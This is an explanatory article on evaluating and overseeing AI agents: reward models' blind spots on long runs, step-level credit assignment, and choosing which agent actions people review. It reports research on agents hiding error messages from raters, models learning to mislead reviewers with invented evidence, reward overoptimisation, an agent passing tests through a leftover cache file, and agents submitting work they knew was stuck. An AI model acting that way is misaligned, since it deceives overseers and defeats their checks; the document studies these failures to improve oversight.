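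The six scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on safety refusals. With only 51 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so all six results are compatible with guessing, but GPT-5's score of 84.8% is too high to be explained that way.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators fell below 50%. This is weaker evidence about long runs than it sounds, because no single run in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens. The longest inputs are probably two runs side by side, and there can't be many of them. When Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by number of turns instead, the judges' accuracy fell less, from 72% on runs of 16 to 20 turns to 66% on runs of more than 30. The scalar models fell from 65% to 52%, close to guessing.

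An evaluator that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in another benchmark four times and let an evaluator pick one attempt. Taking the first attempt gave a score of 48.7. With Qwen-Plus as the evaluator, the score rose to 55.1, about half of the possible gain, since perfect picks would have given 61.5. An evaluator's errors matter more in training than in choosing among four attempts, because the agent can learn to produce the runs that the evaluator overrates.

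### Four blind spots

Wang and colleagues went through the misjudged pairs and describe four patterns, without counting how often each occurs.

Judges can let helpful work early in a run outweigh a violation at the end. In one of the benchmark's pairs, a hospital user gets help with a checklist and a broken dashboard over many messages, then asks for a script to disable a badge check on the bedside kiosks for half an hour. In the better run, the agent refuses and suggests asking for an emergency exception, while in the worse run it provides the script. Judges often fail to mark down the worse run, although the rubric bases the score on the worst moment. They also tend to prefer an agent that says it lacks the tools over one that refuses on principle.

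When a user changes the request partway through, weak judges often reward the agent for completing the original plan. Suppose the blender customer writes after call 6 that they would prefer a replacement jug to a refund. The agent refunds the money anyway, and every call succeeds. A judge that gives credit for completed calls will give this run a high score.

Judges also often prefer an agent that calls a tool first when a direct answer would do. Needless calls can look diligent. In one planning pair, the user asks for the total of 5, 10 and 15, and several messages later asks what would change if the total were 50. The worse run adds up 5, 10 and 15 again. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could learn to make needless calls.

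The fourth pattern is that judges tend to give credit for any retry after an error, even one that can't work. In a drawing task, one agent leaves out part of a colour setting, reads the error message, adds the missing value and succeeds. Another asks for an image, gets only a header back, and sends the identical request again. The refund agent could likewise send a payment to an expired card five times and score well for persistence.

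Even when the choice is correct, the chosen run can be bad. In another pair, a parent asks whether a storm will hit before the end of football practice, and the agent's only tools search for wallpapers. Both runs offer to check the weather with other tools, which don't exist. The preferred run is better only because it doesn't also ask which weather website to use.

### Finding the first mistake

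If the refund agent misreads the policy at call 4 and pays the wrong amount at call 8, training should correct call 4. Fan and colleagues tested whether 20 language models could find mistakes like this. Each model labelled every step as helpful, neutral or wrong, and its labels were compared with those of experts. The experts agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps. They saw suggested labels from three models, which could have biased them, but a second group working without suggestions matched 84% of the original labels.

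The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking switched on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or found that there was none. Gemini 3 Flash and the best open model both labelled too many steps as helpful. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, probably because the value of a search often becomes clear only later.

Accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points, depending on the model, on the longest quarter of runs in each set. Accuracy on individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.5 points. Even customer-service runs, which had the most steps, averaged only about 14, and few would come close to the 50-step examples used above.

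The newest judges in the two benchmarks, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are well behind the best models of December 2026. Newer judges may score higher, and the exact percentages will date quickly. But the gap between judges' scores on short and long runs may not close, since newer agents also produce longer runs.

### When the human rater is wrong

A reward model can also inherit blind spots from its human raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what an agent did. In its main example, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can hide any error message by adding a few characters to a command. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, and the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure.

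Put some invented numbers on this. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, skipping the step is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user discovers it later. A trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and so values it at

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5.

That is higher than −2, so the rater prefers the run that hid its error, and RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. The two runs look equally good to the rater only when the suspicion reaches 40%.

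Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where an agent's work looks better to the rater because the rater overestimates it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent does worse work to prove that it did the work. For example, a suspicious rater may assume that a silent log means the agent skipped a step, so the agent learns to print long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues proved that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, any suboptimal behaviour that RLHF settles on must show at least one of these two faults.

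A developer who knew exactly what each rater saw and believed could correct for some of this. The team tried it in four small cases with simulated raters, whose beliefs are much easier to know than those of real raters, and recovered the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the feedback couldn't identify the best behaviour, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors.

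The simulated raters compared whole trajectories, so using longer pairs would not have helped them. What they needed was access to the hidden error.

Real raters make similar mistakes when they can see everything but don't have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with ordinary RLHF and had people judge the answers before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 raters had three minutes to judge each answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read.

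After RLHF, raters approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

In a second task, ten students rated solutions to programming problems, with ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because they had seen that the students mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. After training, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The programs also became harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

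Nobody had designed the reward to mislead raters. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under tight time limits. They would surely have caught more errors with an afternoon for each answer. Since 2024, developers have moved much of their agent training to results that a program can check, which removes the rater, but the problem remains for work that a program can't check.

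The harm from a flawed reward also depends on how hard the training pushes against it. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this for single answers. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised answers against a small one and checked the results with the large one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When they generated many answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed

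d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. All the while, the small model's score keeps going up. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, which fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that it might be unnecessary.

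If a reward model overrates an agent's retries and needless tool calls, training has more errors to exploit. The peak would probably come sooner than it does for single answers, though the 2022 experiments didn't test agents.

### Which remedies work

The obvious remedy is to train reward models on preferences between whole runs, which could teach them to notice an outdated constraint or a false claim in the final email. Wang and colleagues propose using their pairs for this training but tested only existing models, so they don't show how much it would help. Training on whole runs also wouldn't solve credit assignment, because a preference between two 50-step runs doesn't show which steps made the difference.

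The evidence for training on individual steps is better. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) cut recorded runs just before one of the agent's messages and had five models write the next one. They scored each attempt by comparing its tool calls with the known correct calls, so a refund call with the right order, amount and currency but the wrong card would score 0.75. They used these scores to build 30,000 preference pairs and train a family of reward models called ToolRM.

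The best ToolRM model chose correctly on 71.9% of a function-calling benchmark, up from 57.6% before the training. On multi-turn tasks it improved from 33.5% to 52.1%. An older scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored 61.2% on the same tasks, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Guessing would score 50% for a scalar model, which gives each answer one score, but only 25% for ToolRM, which had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders. ToolRM beat its guessing rate by more than InternLM2-7B-Reward did, even though it had trained only on next steps and these tasks were longer.

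Human labels for individual steps also seem to work. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, and its accuracy on steps in the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. All 1,000 runs come from just 200 tasks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks, unless the team kept the training and test tasks separate. Still, both results suggest that a good part of the reward models' weakness on long runs comes from their training data.

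Judging an agent's steps may help improve its results. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each GAIA question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode chose based only on whether each attempt seemed to succeed, it was right 56.6% of the time. When it also used its own labels for the steps, this rose to 64.2%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain four questions.

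Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested step rewards in actual training. Asking a second language model to judge every step is slow and expensive, so they used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe on the agent's hidden states, its running internal summary of the text, predicted quite well whether a step was correct, as long as the earlier steps were correct too. After a mistake, it became misleading. When Kim and colleagues compared steps that continued an earlier mistake with steps that repaired it, hidden-state probes ranked the repairs lower at least half the time. These probes were measuring whether a step was consistent with the earlier ones, so using them as a reward would have punished the agent for correcting itself.

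PAIR adds a second classifier that combines the first probe's score with data on the model's attention, which held up better after mistakes. The table shows the mean success rate and standard deviation over three training runs for a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5% ± 5.5 | 38.8% ± 3.5 |
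| Language model judging each step | 23.9% ± 4.2 | 42.0% ± 2.8 |
| PAIR | 24.9% ± 4.2 | 45.0% ± 2.5 |

PAIR's lead over the judge on GTA is well within the noise, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. PAIR's gain over outcome-only reward on ToolBench is more convincing. More frequent feedback only helps if it is accurate. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 other ways of giving more detailed rewards, including some of the hidden-state probes. Six of them on GTA and eight on ToolBench did worse than rewarding only the final outcome.

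In the mock shop, a program can check the final state, so the persuasive email doesn't affect the score. But the check covers only what its designer thought of, and a run that happens to end well passes even if the agent took wrong steps along the way. If the agent opened three other customers' records, for example, the payment system won't show it.

Agents can also pass a check without doing the intended work. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. The tests passed, but Cursor needed separate monitoring tools to find out how the model had done it.

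Cursor addresses credit assignment by keeping the final reward and adding a correction at the turn that went wrong. It inserts a short hint into the text the model reads at that turn. In the missing-tool example, the hint is a reminder listing the available tools. For that turn only, training then moves the model's predictions without the hint towards its predictions with the hint. If the refund agent calls a nonexistent tool with probability 0.3, and the hint lowers this to 0.01, training lowers the probability without the hint towards 0.01 too.

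Like DAgger, this method corrects the agent in a situation it reached by itself. The hint can also explain the mistake, which a score can't. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but published no comparison of the model with and without it. The method depends on finding the turn that went wrong, which is harder when the agent misreads a refund policy than when it gets a "Tool not found" error, because misreading a policy produces no error message to mark the turn.

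## Choosing which actions and outputs people should review

To correct an agent at the turn where it went wrong, someone has to find that turn, and people can't read everything an agent does. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and makes ten tool calls for each, that is 10,000 calls. A supervisor who spends a minute on each call can check about 480 in an eight-hour day, or roughly 5%.

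Which 5% to check depends on whether the feedback is meant mainly to improve later runs or to prevent harm in the current one. A few labels could teach the agent a lot if it keeps opening the wrong log file, even though each mistake does almost no harm. Another label on a database deletion will probably teach it little if it already gets 199 out of 200 right, but the one mistake could be a disaster for the shop.

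### Labels that teach the most

Active learning means choosing which cases people label so that the model learns the most from each label. Its simplest form, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases where the model is least certain. For a reward model, those are the pairs of answers where the predicted probability that people prefer answer A is near 0.5. If the prediction is 0.95, the label will usually confirm it, and the model learns less.

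A prediction of 0.5 can mean that the reward model has too little data, or that the two answers are equally good. More labels help only in the first case, because people will stay split over equally good answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about the water in food is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." provides no useful information, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which classification people think is right. Uncertainty sampling could easily pick the uninformative pair, because a good reward model should score those two answers about the same.

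One way around this is to train several reward models and pick the pairs they disagree about. If a fraction q of the models prefers answer A, the variance of their votes is

q × (1 − q),

the measure that *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses. Three models that all prefer A give 0, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.22.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called the method a crude approximation. When they compared it with random selection, the results were mixed, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement made the agent worse. The method did better in a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, which used programs in place of human teachers. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning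 with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement sampling because it reliably produced the best agents in that comparison.

Votes discard how confident each model is. If all three models predict something close to 0.5, tiny differences can split the vote over two equally good answers. Expected information gain uses the full predictions instead:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction), where H(q) = −q log₂(q) − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

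H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If every model predicts 0.5, both terms are 1 and the gain is 0. If half the models predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the gain from a label is 0.53 bits. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two pairs as equally useful because their average predictions are the same.

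### How many labels this saves

Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks, all built on one shared language model, predict which answer in each pair people would prefer, and the method requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance. After every 64 labels, it updates both the reward model and the language model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a version of RLHF that used 200,000 labels on answers from the starting model.

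Only part of that tenfold saving comes from picking informative pairs. The method also collects labels on the current model's answers and adds a small constant to the training signal, which stops performance from collapsing partway through training. A version that updated continuously but chose its pairs at random also did much better than the 200,000-label baseline. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier studies at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. Their figure of 1,000 times, for a million labels, is an extrapolation.

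No people took part in the experiment, either. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices both supplied the labels and judged the finished language models. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have agreed with the final scores, or whether the language models had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Choosing among a model's usual answers also has a limit, because reviewers can't reward the behaviour a developer wants if none of those answers contains it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a model is unlikely to produce a new and correct mathematical proof by chance, and proposes deliberately encouraging unfamiliar answers. This is harmless in a chat experiment or a mock shop, but an agent that tries unfamiliar refund procedures on real customers could harm them.

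Reducing the number of labels matters more when each one takes longer to produce. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 spent on computing. The team thought that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. If judging one long agent run takes 15 minutes, 5,000 labels take 1,250 hours, and even halving that number would matter. However, the best evidence for such savings concerns short answers. Asghari and colleagues leave agents, whose actions have delayed consequences, to future work.

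### The bias in a chosen sample

Runs that a program selects for difficulty are not a representative sample of all runs. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 runs this month went wrong, and the program sends 1,000 runs to reviewers, including 300 of the bad ones. The reviewers see a failure rate of 30%, although the true rate is 5%. If the shop uses those reviews to compare two versions of the agent, the result also depends on which runs the program flagged.

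A random sample of the remaining runs corrects this. If reviewers also read 180 of the other 9,000, they should find about four failures. Each of the 180 represents 50 runs, so the estimate is 300 + 4 × 50 = 500 failures, which is the correct total. The estimate is noisy, though, because a sample that small could easily contain two or six failures, which would put the estimated overall rate at 4% or 6%.

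Developers can correct training data in the same way, by weighting each label by one over the probability that its case was selected. This only works if every case has some chance of selection. A method that always picks the pair with the most disagreement gives every other pair no chance, and weighting can't make up for cases that nobody labelled. Uneven labelling may have hurt the results of Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. On most of the games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and one possible explanation they gave was that contractors labelled at irregular rates, which bunched the labels in narrow parts of the game.

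A worse problem with selection by disagreement is that it misses mistakes all the models share. The hundred networks in Asghari and colleagues' method all take the same language model's representation of an answer as input, so they may well make the same mistakes. Even models from different companies can do so. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predict whether attempts at 100 coding tasks would succeed. Before any work began, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would have missed most of the errors.

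### When a check is worth its cost

To prevent harm, a developer has to consider what happens if the action is wrong, as well as how likely that is. Let p now be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c the reviewer's catch rate, and k the cost of a review in the same units as the loss. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the shop pays k, and a wrong action still gets through with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost is

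k + (1 − c) × p × L.

The review is worthwhile if this is less than p × L, which simplifies to

c × p × L > k.

Take three actions and a review that costs 2.

| Action | Error probability p | Loss L | Expected loss p × L | Loss prevented at c = 0.8 | Loss prevented at c = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| Email a customer | 0.03 | 200 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.84 |
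| Delete a database | 0.005 | 20,000 | 100 | 80 | 14 |

The email is worth checking if the reviewer catches more than about 33% of errors, and the deletion is worth checking above 2%. A reviewer who catches 80% should therefore check both, while one who catches 14% should check only the deletion. Nobody should check the log read, since even a perfect reviewer would spend 2 to save 0.1.

Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the log read first and the deletion last, the reverse of ranking by expected loss. But if the purpose of review is to teach the agent, putting the log read first may be right. A right-or-wrong label provides at most as much information as the entropy of the result, which is 0.47 bits for the log read, 0.19 for the email and 0.05 for the deletion.

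Like the earlier calculation for review points, the rule assumes that false alarms and repairs cost nothing. A deletion script may take half an hour to read and an email one minute, so if the supervisor's hours are fixed, the shop should start with the actions where review saves the most per minute.

### Passing a decision to someone else

C. K. Chow studied the same trade-off in 1970, when he worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, the system should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the system should answer if that probability is above 80%. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

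Chow's rule is the expected-loss rule with a perfect reviewer, where d is k / L. For the email, d is 2 / 200, or 0.01, so the agent should send it without a check only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. For the deletion, the threshold is 99.99%. A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold to 1 − k / (c × L), where c is the catch rate, because review prevents fewer errors. At a catch rate of 0.14, the threshold for the email is about 93%, so an agent that is right 97% of the time should send it without a check.

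DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that no other threshold does as well when the agent's confidence is accurate and the person is always right, and that a constant bias in the confidence raises the expected cost. But accurate confidence is hard to get. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the exact probabilities that Chow's rule needs are impossible to obtain in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly with bad estimates. The problem is worst for the deletion. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 deletions without a mistake, so it's much simpler to have someone approve every deletion.

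Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every escalation, however good the person is at that kind of case. Suppose the shop's agent judges 90% of damage photos correctly and the supervisor 85%, while the agent judges 70% of delivery disputes correctly and the supervisor 95%. The shop should send the disputes to the supervisor and leave the photos with the agent, even the ones that look difficult, unless the supervisor does better on those. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to make this choice. The training loss depends on the system's own mistakes when it answers, and on the expert's mistakes and a penalty for asking when it defers.

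Minimising that loss directly is computationally intractable, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, devised one based on the usual training loss for classifiers. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) credits them with the first substitute of this kind whose minimum also minimises the true loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers choosing among several experts, which can be people or other models, each with a separate cost. These methods all need records of how well each expert handles each kind of case, and those records go out of date when the supervisor leaves or the agent is upgraded.

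### Asking for help at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even when a model's confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model lists four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a score. KnowNo keeps the options that score above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

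The threshold comes from a calibration set of 400 situations in which people had already marked the right option. For 85% coverage, the basic method sets the threshold so that the right option passes in at least 341 of them. In a new situation of the same kind, there is then at least an 85% chance that KnowNo keeps the right option. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration set they drew. If the person always picks the right option when KnowNo keeps it, the robot also completes at least 85% of its tasks.

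For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences. It gives each sequence the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the entire task and doesn't weaken as steps are added. In 50 trials of sorting food on a table, with a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74%, against 38% without help. However, it asked for help often, at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The guarantee still holds with a weak language model, but the robot asks more often. In a kitchen task, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

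The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set. That will no longer be true for the shop once it changes its refund policy or starts selling furniture. The person also has to answer correctly, the text the model reads has to describe the scene correctly, and the robot has to be able to carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo reached the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

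Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. KnowNo could meet its 85% target even if all its failures were on the most damaging actions. A developer who wants to protect the database needs a separate, much higher target for deletions, and enough past deletions to calibrate it.

Other methods start from how much time people have available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extended DAgger to robots that decide when to hand over control. The developer sets a budget for human help, such as 1% of time steps, and the robot asks for help when a situation is unusually novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several copies of its policy on different samples of the human demonstrations and checking how much their proposed actions vary. A separate network estimates risk by predicting the chance of completing the task from the current situation.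 With a 1% budget, the thresholds for novelty and risk are each set so that the top 1% of situations the robot has already met would exceed them.

Novelty and risk correspond roughly to the two aims of review. A demonstration in an unfamiliar situation teaches the robot something new, and a takeover in a risky one can rescue the task. After training with ThriftyDAgger on a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either the novelty trigger or the risk trigger lowered this to 49. When people watched constantly and decided for themselves when to step in, the trained robot succeeded in 57. ThriftyDAgger required more human actions per successful training episode than constant watching did, about 44 compared with 20, because each takeover lasted longer.

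Hoque and colleagues also had ten people look after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With the best earlier method in which robots ask for help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the players found 21 pairs. When people had to watch all three robots and didn't play the game, the robots also completed only 5.1 tasks.

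A budget is practical for a shop with one supervisor, but having one doesn't help the shop judge whether it's the right size. The top 1% of situations may include checks that aren't worth making, or leave out dozens that are. The two triggers can also exceed the budget together. In the ring task, novelty led to handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%. Risk here is only the probability of failure, so to protect the database, the shop would have to multiply it by the loss a failure would cause.

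### How well agents' confidence predicts failure

All these methods need some estimate of when the agent is likely to be wrong. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent for its probability of success. That probability should be calibrated, meaning that tasks with a stated 80% chance succeed about 80% of the time. It should also separate successes from failures. Researchers measure separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

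Kaddour and colleagues measured both on their 100 coding tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again after reading the finished code.

| Model | Predicted success, after reading the code | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
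| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Every model was far too confident, and none was much better than chance at spotting its failures. Reading the code seemed to make the estimates worse, perhaps because the solutions looked plausible, though with 100 tasks the difference could be noise. If a developer sent code to a person only when the agent gave it less than a 70% chance of success, no one would have read most of the broken code, because 72% of the estimates for failed attempts in the standard after-the-fact review were 70% or higher.

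Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of judging whether the code was correct cut that share to 45%. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on the failed attempts, as a developer would want, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. GPT's confidence fell equally on good and bad code. Simple rescaling made GPT's estimates well calibrated on average, but it can't change their order, so it wouldn't help a developer choose which code to check.

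Waiting for the agent to express doubt mid-run didn't help much either. Stated confidence usually dropped as a run went on, by about the same amount whether the attempt was succeeding or failing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the run.

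Lin and colleagues point out that good confidence scores for single steps don't guarantee a good score for the whole run. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence at each of ten steps and is right at each step 90% of the time, so its step scores are perfectly calibrated. The share of runs without an error still depends on how the errors are distributed. It is 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in the same runs, and zero if no two fall in the same run.

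Training can improve the signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its confidence at every step, with a reward for matching the eventual result of the run. The AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three text-based environments. Most of the gain came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. The method would therefore help a shop decide at the start which complaints to give to a person, but it would be less useful for deciding when the supervisor should look during a run.

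The agent's internal activations may be a better source than its words. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that activations gave a far more reliable signal than the generated text or statistics on the model's attention, and required no extra runs or changes to the prompt. But when Kim and colleagues tested probes as step rewards, the ones that read hidden states became misleading once the agent had made a mistake.

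An agent's overconfidence is least likely to keep an action from being reviewed when the stakes are highest. GPT-5.2 Codex put its chance of failure at 27% when it was 65%, an underestimate by a factor of 2.4. If the shop's agent underestimated its error rates by the same factor, the email's figure at a catch rate of 0.8 would fall from 4.8 to just under 2, and the supervisor would no longer see the email. The deletion's figure would fall from 80 to 33, and the deletion would still be well worth checking. A developer can also set the losses by hand for each type of action, or have a classifier screen the actions, without relying on the agent's confidence.

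### Whether agents escalate when they should

An agent with a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be right still has to use that estimate when deciding whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a statistic on how reliable a simple prediction was for similar cases, so the researchers could find the accuracy at which each model switched from escalating to acting.

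The switching points varied widely. GPT-5-mini acted about half the time when the accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Two models escalated most cases at any accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a developer who replaces one model with another could, without realizing it, change how often the agent asks for help. When the prompt left out the statistic, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to the real 78%, but only because underestimates of up to 38 points on loans offset overestimates of up to 27 points on toxic comments.

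DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. This helped most when the models also reasoned before deciding. The share of correct choices rose from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers then trained the Qwen model to write out the expected-cost calculation, and it made the right choice almost every time, even on a dataset and cost ratios it hadn't trained on together. When they removed the accuracy statistic, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% because the model made up a number to put in the formula. The calculation is easy to teach, but real agents rarely have a reliable estimate of their accuracy to use in it.

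Escalation also matters when the instructions are incomplete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed, made vague or contradicted. A database request might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those that targeted one of these problems. The table shows how often the models solved a task within three attempts.

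| Model | Database tasks, everything given | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, everything given | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked many vague questions about the databases. Claude often noticed the problem but continued anyway. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work.

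Asking everything at the start wouldn't have solved this, because Claude found 11% of the gaps when it saw only the database request, compared with 61% when it could explore. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by giving it 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks carried over to software tasks, and vice versa.

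The results from April are already out of date. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 80% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77%. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 24% in April and now scores 38%. But the best score in the December ranking has doubled since Opus 4.6, so agents have become much better at asking for missing information.

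They may not have become equally good at spotting their own mistakes. Every task in the benchmark is missing information, so an agent that always expects a gap will do well, and the solve rate doesn't count its unnecessary questions. The simulated colleague also answers immediately and is never wrong. Most importantly, an agent can only ask about a problem it has noticed. If the refund agent misreads the policy at call 4, it has all the information it needs and no reason to ask. Requiring a person to approve every refund above a certain amount could still stop the payment. For smaller refunds, reviewing a random sample would at least let the shop estimate how often this happens.

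## How well people review agent actions

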